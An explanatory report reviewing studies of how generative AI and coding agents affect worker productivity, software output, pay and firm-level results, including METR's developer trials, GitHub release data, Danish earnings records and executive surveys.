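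The advert titles are the clearest case of a model that the company hadn't fine-tuned for its task. Adverts with the model's titles got fewer views and clicks, and Fang and colleagues think this is because it left out keywords that shoppers search for. They conclude that such specialised tasks need fine-tuning. That may be right, but they didn't test a fine-tuned version, and they mention that Google may have given less prominence to titles it recognised as AI-written. The comparison was also with titles written by the sellers, who presumably knew what their customers look for.

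AI increased sales mainly because more people bought something; those who did buy spent about as much as before. Returns didn't increase, which suggests that the extra sales didn't come from misleading descriptions or pushy messages. For products with AI-written descriptions, returns fell by 3.9%. Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the uses together added about $5 per customer per year in sales, not profit.

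### Assigned tasks and whole jobs

The trials measured different things, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the effects on whole jobs are clearly smaller than those on short tasks that suit the model.

| Trial | Work | Tool | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Short writing tasks | ChatGPT | 40% less time, 18% higher quality |
| Consultants, suitable exercise | Assigned tasks | GPT-4 | About 25% faster, 32% higher quality |
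| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | One day on a real problem | GPT-4 with recommended prompts | Quality up 0.37 standard deviations for individuals |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Months of support chats | Fine-tuned GPT model | 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Dillon and colleagues | Six months of office work | Copilot | 11% less time on email, no change in meetings |
| Ni and colleagues | Four weeks of support chats | Fine-tuned Qwen models | Chats 1.1% shorter |

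Researchers who assign a task usually choose one that a model can help with, and participants know they are supposed to try the model. In a real job, such tasks take up only part of the week, and people often forget or choose not to use the model for them. Copilot users also completed their documents only slightly faster, if at all, a much smaller gain than Noy and Zhang found for writing. Support work is a partial exception because agents do much the same task all day, so a tool that helps with chats helps with most of the job.

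None of the trials gave some workers a fine-tuned model and others the off-the-shelf version, so the table doesn't show whether fine-tuning makes a tool more or less useful at work. The two fine-tuned tools were both used in customer service, and their effects were very different. Fine-tuning probably matters most where a company has its own conventions, as it did for Dialpad's call outcomes. For general writing and brainstorming, off-the-shelf models produced substantial gains as early as 2023.

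### Who gains most

Weaker workers usually gained more. In the consulting experiment, people in the lower half of the skill range improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%. Noy and Zhang also found that the gap between weaker and stronger workers narrowed. Brynjolfsson's explanation, that the model passes on the habits of the company's best workers, can't fully explain this, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had no special training on the best consultants or marketers. A simpler possibility is that these models produce decent work on common tasks, which helps people more if their own work would have been poor. Similarly, new and infrequent customers responded most to the AI features on the shopping site.

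Using AI well is a separate skill from doing the job well. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend three days teaching themselves how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final exam and the other group 48%. Neither a student's grades nor their earlier knowledge of the subject clearly affected how much ChatGPT helped, but those who were better at prompting it and checking its answers gained more.

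The study is weaker evidence about work than its title suggests, because its participants were students learning for an exam. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the other, so the remaining students may not be comparable. The paper is also inconsistent about whether students rated their own skill with AI or the researchers inferred it from their behaviour. Beginners who got a list of topics to study in order scored 45%, compared with 38% for those who had ChatGPT alone, though this difference is only weakly significant. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

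### What newer models might change

The large workplace trials all ended by October 2024, so they provide little evidence of how much GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would help the same workers. A current model would probably more often spot the clue that GPT-4 missed in the consultants' interview notes, and it should write better replies for support agents. But a better model alone wouldn't have changed Alibaba's refund rules or led the office workers who never opened Copilot to try it.

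The bigger change may be in what people ask the model to do. Copilot and the support assistants offered summaries, drafts and suggestions, and a person still did the job. Current agents can sometimes complete a whole assignment. Fable 5.2, for example, completed 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to an acceptable standard. To measure how much such agents help an ordinary office, a firm would have to give them to some teams and not others for several months, count the finished work, and include the hours people spent checking it.

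## Does AI make software developers faster?

Software developers were among the first people to use agents at work, and several groups of researchers have timed their work. One trial found that AI more than halved the time a job took, while another found that it made experienced developers slower. The tools changed a lot between the two trials, from programs that suggest the next few lines of code to agents that can write a whole feature, but the choice of tasks also affects the results. In the newer trials, developers mostly used off-the-shelf models inside scaffolding such as Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

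### The first measurements

The most famous early figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). Programmers with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, wrote a simple web server in about 56% less time than those without it. The participants could see the automatic tests that their server had to pass, and the model had probably learned from many similar programs in its training data. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that most software work isn't like this.

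Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at three companies, covering 4,867 developers doing their real jobs, and found that an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. This is good evidence of an increase, but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

The three company trials counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review. Becker and colleagues note that AI can raise this kind of count without anyone getting more done, for example if developers start splitting the same change into several smaller requests.

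### Sixteen developers on their own projects

Becker and colleagues at METR designed a trial to avoid both problems. Between February and June 2025, they paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks in open-source projects the developers knew well. On average, a developer had worked on the project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

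Each developer first listed tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they had to work without generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked, including time spent revising code after review.

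The team estimated the effect of AI with a regression that takes the difficulty of each task into account. One way to write it is

$$\log T = a + bA + c \log F + \varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the forecast misses. The percentage change in time is then $e^b - 1$. The simple averages differed by 34%, but the coin happened to give slightly harder tasks to the AI side. After the regression corrected for this, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

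Everyone had expected the opposite.

| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| The developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought afterwards that AI had cut the time to about 80 minutes, but the typical result was closer to 119. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a decent idea of which tasks would take longest but were wrong mainly about whether AI would help. This mistake is easy to make because a developer does each task only once, either with or without AI, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

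### What slowed them down

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than they did without it, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model, checking its output and doing nothing visible. Waiting took up about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work about 9%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, so they often prompted the model, read its code and then discarded it.

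Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the developers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from help, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Another was that the projects were big and complicated, which the developers thought made the models perform worse. The models' output was also unreliable, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge about each project, which is the same problem the retailer's model has with broken lamps.

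The fifth cause was the developers' optimism about AI. They could always choose not to use it, so if they had judged its value correctly on every task, it could hardly have slowed them down. But they used it on more than 80% of the recorded tasks where they had the choice.

These explanations are more tentative than the main result. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial is too small to support firm conclusions about subgroups of developers or tasks.

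### Objections to the result

Many people suspected the developers just hadn't learned to use the tools. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that their experience with language models varied. Nearly all had used one before, but only 44% had used Cursor. But those who had used Cursor slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Someone with hundreds of hours of practice might still do better.

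Another worry is that people in an AI experiment use AI more than they normally would. Some participants said they had done this, but they slowed down about as much as the others did.

The objection that time isn't the only thing that matters is harder to answer. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and most kept using Cursor. When AI was allowed, developers also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take. The extra code may have included useful work, such as more thorough tests, as well as padding. Reviewers saw little difference in quality between changes made when AI was allowed and when it wasn't.

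The tasks were also short, and METR had developers work on them one at a time. This suited the tools of early 2025, but a developer today can give an agent a bug to fix and work on something else until it finishes.

The trial is therefore reasonably good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed down experts on code they knew well. It doesn't show that those tools slowed down beginners or people starting new projects. Becker and colleagues expected better models to help even these experts, and said that better scaffolding and fine-tuning on the project's own code might also help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could already get the core of many of these tasks right, though it usually left out documentation or tests.

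### The developers who wouldn't give up AI

METR tried to repeat the experiment with better tools. From August 2025 it recruited 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

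Either speed-up could be due to chance. The change among the original developers, from 19% slower to 18% faster, is larger than chance would usually produce, although only 10 of the 16 came back. But METR considers the new figures unreliable, because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part because the trial would have made them do half of their tasks without AI. Others joined but held back certain tasks. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had done this. One avoided submitting work that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours, in case it was randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged developers further.

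An example shows how this hides a speed-up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI shortens six of them by only 5% and cuts the other four to half an hour each.

| Tasks in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 13.4 | 33% |
| Nine (one of the best four held back) | 18 | 12.9 | 28% |
| Six (all of the best four held back) | 12 | 11.4 | 5% |

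The developer would save a third of their time by using AI on every task, but if they hold back the four tasks where AI would help most, the trial measures a saving of 5%. Random assignment can't fix this, because it applies only to tasks the developer has already submitted. If AI enthusiasts stay out of the trial altogether, the average saving measured across developers is also too low.

The bias depends on how many tasks are missing. Holding back one task in the example barely matters. METR thinks only a minority of tasks and developers were missing, which limits the bias, but the missing developers probably included the heaviest users of AI.

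In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate the hidden effect. Over the whole dataset, tasks took 6% less time with AI. Tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour took 12% less. TFD then arrived at a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones would have been near the top of the observed range.

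That isn't an upper limit, because AI may well save more time on the tasks that people refuse to do by hand than on any they submitted, as with the developer who avoided 20-hour jobs. On the other hand, TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured AI. METR found that up to half of developers held back *some* tasks, which is very different from half of all tasks being missing.

The trial had other problems. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. After talking to participants, METR thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but couldn't say by how much.

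### Three times the speed, up to twice the value

Asking people how much AI helps them is much easier than testing them without it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, and it published the results in May. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, which would mean their work took 67% less time. When METR asked how much more *valuable* AI had made their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

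The two figures differ because people do different things once they have AI. Suppose a researcher does 36 hours of normal work in a week and spends another four using AI to build a project website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the researcher is 3.9 times as fast. But without AI, the researcher would not have built the website. If the website is worth no more to the project than four hours of normal work, the week is no more valuable than it was before.

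METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger. It asked about value in several ways, such as how many months the person would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of that person, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. The answers were roughly consistent with one another, but they could still all be wrong.

There are good reasons to think the answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the slowdown result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

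Survey respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial provides an indirect check on that estimate, because its developers held a similar belief at about that time and the trial found that they were 19% slower with AI. The survey's estimate for March 2026 could easily be too high as well, but not necessarily by the same amount, so subtracting the old error wouldn't reliably correct it.

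### Estimating the time savings from transcripts

Coding agents keep a record of each session, which gives researchers something better than memory to work from. A researcher at METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. Dividing this by the time that the staff member had actually spent gives the time savings factor:

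$$\text{time savings factor} = \frac{\text{estimated time without AI}}{\text{time spent with AI}}$$

The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest factor ran an average of more than two main agents at once, while the others mostly ran one. This suggests that METR's trials, in which developers did one task at a time, may have missed an important source of speed.

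METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff were. Both numbers in the ratio are uncertain. The model's estimates were usually higher than people's own, though typically within a factor of two to three. To measure the time spent, the researcher counted every ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message, so half an hour spent reading the agent's code without sending a message would not be counted.

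People also use agents for things they wouldn't otherwise do. In a sample of eight code changes by one staff member, about three and a half were work of this kind, and they accounted for 47% of the time the eight were estimated to take without AI. Agents also help with only part of the working day. If someone codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings, they do 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours. That makes them 2.5 times as fast overall, assuming all the coding was worth doing.

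The method provides fairly convincing evidence that agents save time on the jobs people give them, but it can't measure how much more useful work the seven people did, because they chose which jobs to hand over.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR has also studied the output of an entire company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes how METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

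Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

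Doubling the pace of AI progress can require more than doubling each researcher's speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of this project, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve both because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each had contributed one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributed one, researchers would have to triple their contribution to three to double the total to four. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.

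Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so AI can speed up only part of their work. In a simple model, the rate at which they find better methods is proportional to

$$L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the amount of research labour, $C$ is the computing power for experiments and $\alpha$ is how much labour matters. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so $\alpha = 0.5$. If AI increases only $L$, it has to increase it by the square of the desired speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's final guess is about 10 times.

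Anthropic staff gave a similar estimate, informally reporting that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's result depends heavily on $\alpha$ and self-reports of this sort have been badly wrong before. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, for instance, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 falls to roughly 3 to 5. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

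Outsiders can't check most of the case for the doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, the missing parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration.

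The public evidence is weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but grants that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Benchmarks also favor tasks that are easy to score, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

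Redaction doesn't make the finding false, and METR had better access than any outside group before it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR publicly disagreed with the company, judging it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. But the assessment is an expert judgment about one company, whose staff use models that nobody else can get, so it is little help in estimating how much a developer at the retailer would gain from Claude Code.

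### How to measure current agents

None of METR's trials compares developers who have Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra with developers who have no AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied slightly older agents using data from 718 firms up to March 2026. They found that developers submitted 23% more pull requests after their firm adopted agents, though much less of this extra code turned into finished software. The 23% figure is an average over everyone at the firm, including people who rarely used the agents.

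METR has begun testing a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all the participants tried to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody could hold back a task, because METR had chosen it. However, the result covers a single task, which was well suited to agents because a program's running time is easy to measure. The pilot also compared the two models only with each other, not with working without AI.

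Another solution is to study people who haven't started using agents yet, since they don't have to give anything up and so have no reason to avoid the trial. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited such people from the social sciences and gave 400 of them free access to Claude Code for two months. Compared with a control group, they had begun 14% more empirical projects six months later, but the number of papers they finished and sent out was no higher. However, people who still hadn't adopted agents in March 2026 may have had less use for them, and many in the control group used other AI tools. Such trials are also getting harder to run, because regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's survey doubled to 40% by October.

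A study of how much current agents help experienced developers would probably have to combine parts of these designs. A manager, not the developer, would pick real tasks from the project's backlog before they were randomly assigned. Each developer would get a batch of perhaps ten tasks, to be done either all with AI or all without it. Timing the batch instead of each task would let developers run several agents at once. Reviewers who didn't know which batches had used AI would decide whether the code was good enough to accept.

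Such a trial could be fairly small if the gains are as large as developers believe. METR's first trial used 246 tasks and estimated the effect to within about 20 percentage points. If AI now halves the time a task takes, about 60 tasks with similar variation should be enough to detect the effect, though somewhat more would be needed if the tasks came in batches from the same few people.

The main obstacle to measuring how useful agents are is the cost of paying people to work without them, which rises as agents become more useful. One developer said a job would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. At $150 an hour, that job would cost $300 if the trial assigned it to be done with AI and $3,000 if it did not.

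## Why faster tasks have added little to output, pay and national productivity

Faster coding helps a company's customers only if the code ends up in software they can use. Somebody still has to check it, fit it into the existing program and release a new version. In other work, field experiments found that AI saved office workers and support agents some time, but a retailer doesn't sell more goods just because its staff spend less time on email.

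The evidence so far suggests that pass-through from faster tasks to output, pay and national productivity is usually low. This evidence is clearest for software, because programmers record almost every step on GitHub, a website where they store and share their projects.

### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who was using AI to study more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take an assignment, work on it alone and submit the result for review.

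These tools weren't assigned at random, and people often try a new tool just as they get busy. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had submitted code on the same date a year earlier. They used the previous year because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately. They then compared how the two developers' activity changed.

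The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved batch of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for other people to use.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added up (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
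| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none possible | +30% |

The last column gives the study's main result, that commits increased by 180% but projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%. Press reports often give a larger contrast, with 741% more lines of code and only 20% more releases. Those figures are also correct, but they cover only interactive agents, and lines of code exaggerate the work done because agents tend to write long-winded code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* summarizes the study as showing that developers with AI "don't release as much new software", which could be misread to mean that they release less than other developers, when they release more.

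The totals combine figures from different groups of people. The autocomplete figures come from developers who adopted it in 2022, and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, many of whom probably had autocomplete already. The percentages are also averages of each person's own change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so the total amount of code probably rose by less than the table suggests.

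The release figures exclude anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, which Demirer and colleagues had to leave out. For Claude Code, this cut the sample from about 17,300 developers to 2,800. The gain may therefore be smaller for releases than for commits partly because the two figures cover different developers, though the same pattern appeared among developers with similar levels of activity. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but hardly at all among users of GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex.

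To check whether busy periods explained the results, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by 23% after developers adopted it. Even if that entire increase came from people adopting Docker at busy times, the increase with interactive agents was almost five times as large.

GitHub's public records leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves. Chen and Stratton had access to firms' private work records, including meeting calendars, and found that code review became the bottleneck after firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer and received more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

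### Why unlimited code wouldn't mean unlimited software

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which the least productive step limits the output of the whole chain. Software passes through six stages, from lines of code to releases. At each stage after the first, people combine what arrives from the previous stage with their own effort. If the previous stage delivers $A$ times as much and people's effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

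$$\frac{y_{\text{new}}}{y_{\text{old}}} = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how heavily the stage depends on the previous stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, extra of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. If it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at about 0.25, which makes $\rho$ about −3, so extra code is of little use without extra human effort.

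Suppose for illustration that a stage depends equally on both inputs, so $\theta = 0.5$, and that AI makes 2.8 times as much available, the equivalent of a 180% increase. Output then grows by about 24%:

$$\left(0.5 \times 2.8^{-3} + 0.5\right)^{-1/3} \approx 1.24$$

With unlimited AI input, the first term disappears and output grows by a factor of $0.5^{-1/3} \approx 1.26$, or 26%. A vastly better AI would therefore add only two more percentage points.

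The equal weights are an assumption. The value that best fits the data is $\theta = 0.75$, which raises the two figures to 52% and 59% for a single stage. But code has to get through five such stages to become a release, and each one absorbs part of the gain. Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code, the formula gives these results:

| Output | Measured increase with autocomplete | Increase in the model |
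|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete had already produced nearly all of that gain in 2022. But interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they must have helped with more than writing code. They can, for example, summarise a change for its reviewer. Help at a late stage raises releases more because fewer stages remain to reduce its effect.

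The model's results are much less certain than the measurements. It fits two numbers to five data points and assumes that all stages work alike, and Demirer and colleagues call it highly stylised. The upper limit is also very sensitive to $\sigma$. With equal weights, it is 26% when $\sigma$ is 0.25, 100% when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 700% when $\sigma$ is 0.75.

The model also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, though a team might well move people there. Suppose a new feature takes 20 hours to write and 20 hours to review and release. If an agent does all the writing and the developers spend the saved time reviewing, they can finish twice as many features. The gain would be much smaller if one senior engineer still had to review everything.

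### New apps that few people use

A new app may go unused. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in several online stores and measured how much people used each month's new apps in the first three months after release.

The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. In Google's Android store, the number partly recovered after a long decline. It changed little on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

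Total use of new apps didn't rise in any of the stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or people have no time to find and try them. If attention is the problem, better coding agents won't help much, because people have only so many hours to spend on their phones. Ratings and downloads are also a poor measure of value. An app that one family uses to share out chores would look like a failure. So would a program that a retailer's employee writes to check delivery dates, and it might not appear in the data at all. Agents make such small programs much easier to write.

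### Pay and working hours in Denmark

Denmark has some of the best data on whether time savings reach workers' pay. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers.

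Chatbots were already common. About 43% of employers encouraged their use and only 6% banned them. According to the 2025 version of the paper, users saved about 3% of their working time on average, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week.

Using difference-in-differences, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of AI use on earnings or recorded hours through December 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. AI users earned more than similar colleagues, by about 9% if their employer encouraged AI and 4% if it didn't, but that gap existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

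This result is less decisive because the time savings were so small. If employers had passed on half of a 3% saving, pay would have risen by 1.5%, which could easily have gone undetected. Stronger evidence is that earnings didn't rise either for people who reported saving over an hour a day, or for people at workplaces that combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot. Among users, 97.7% said that chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

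Among users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some of these other tasks existed only because of AI. Teachers had to detect homework written with chatbots, and lawyers had to draft rules for using chatbots. Checking AI's output and dealing with ethics or compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% said AI had given them extra work.

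Output may have risen even if pay stayed flat. An employer can keep the benefit as profit, or workers may accept the same pay for an easier job. Humlum and Vestergaard had financial data on firms only up to 2022, so they couldn't check whether firms with chatbots produced more.

Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, especially into IT support and office work. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change jobs to earn more, so comparing these users with non-users who also switched would be more informative.

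The survey took place before coding agents became common, and chatbots have improved greatly since. The study is good evidence that two years of widespread chatbot use had little effect on pay, but it can't show what effect agents have had in 2026.

### What executives have noticed

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity (sales per employee) over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

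The executives reported an average productivity gain of 0.29% over the three years. If those who saw no effect count as zero, the remaining 11% must have reported an average gain of about 2.6%. That is noticeable for a firm, but far below the gains in most experiments on single tasks.

Executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the gain so far. American executives expected 2.25%. Across the four countries, executives expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so about half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. But American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

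Few executives could detect a 0.3% gain in sales that go up and down by several per cent a year for other reasons, so many of those who reported no effect may have had a small one. The executives' forecasts are harder to trust than their reports of past effects, because most of them had not yet seen any benefit on which to base an estimate.

Firms can also have AI without using it heavily. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes adoption among US firms as widespread but shallow. The executives in its survey reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived.

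Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely too. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses Census Bureau data to put the American figure at about 18% at the end of 2025. The gap between 18% and 69% is probably due mostly to differences in which firms were surveyed and how the question was asked. If the lower figure is closer to the truth for the whole economy, most American firms weren't using AI and so couldn't have gained directly from using it.

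### Small shops that grew by half

Small online shops in China have seen much larger gains. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a shopping platform that built generative AI into the software its sellers use every day. From April 2024, sellers could use it to make product pictures, videos and titles. In July the platform added tools for planning promotions, comparing a shop with its competitors, finding suppliers and answering customers. The system was free for the first month and then cost about $14 a month.

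Barwick and colleagues matched shops that adopted the AI with similar shops that did not, focusing on those with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly because orders rose by 47.0%. The smallest shops grew most in percentage terms. Staff also spent less time on each order. Total sales by existing shops increased and more new shops opened where customers had found it hardest to judge products or find the right one, so the growth didn't just come at the expense of other sellers.

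The shops chose whether to adopt, so some may have signed up because they were already planning to expand. A second statistical method, designed to deal with this problem, gave similar results. But a 51.6% increase in sales is surprisingly large for a $14 subscription, and it is about three times the largest gain in the randomised trials at another shopping site. The increase in sales also doesn't show whether profit rose.

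Two features of the Chinese system may explain why so much of its benefit reached the shops' output. It helped with several steps at once, so a shop that listed more products could also promote them and answer more questions. The platform had also already done the difficult technical work, using its own models and data from all its sellers. A shop that bought an ordinary chatbot subscription would have had to do much of that work itself, so these results don't show what an off-the-shelf model would achieve alone.

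In an experiment that Barwick and colleagues cite, a chatbot adviser helped small-business owners who were already doing well and hurt those who were struggling. Both groups got similar advice but chose to follow different parts of it.

### The claim that 95% of company AI projects fail

The most quoted figure on company results is that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. News stories often turned this into the claim that 95% of AI projects fail.

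The team interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The companies aren't a representative sample, and the percentages are based on what people said in interviews, not on company accounts. The report gives separate figures for general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and for tools that a company builds or buys for a particular job.

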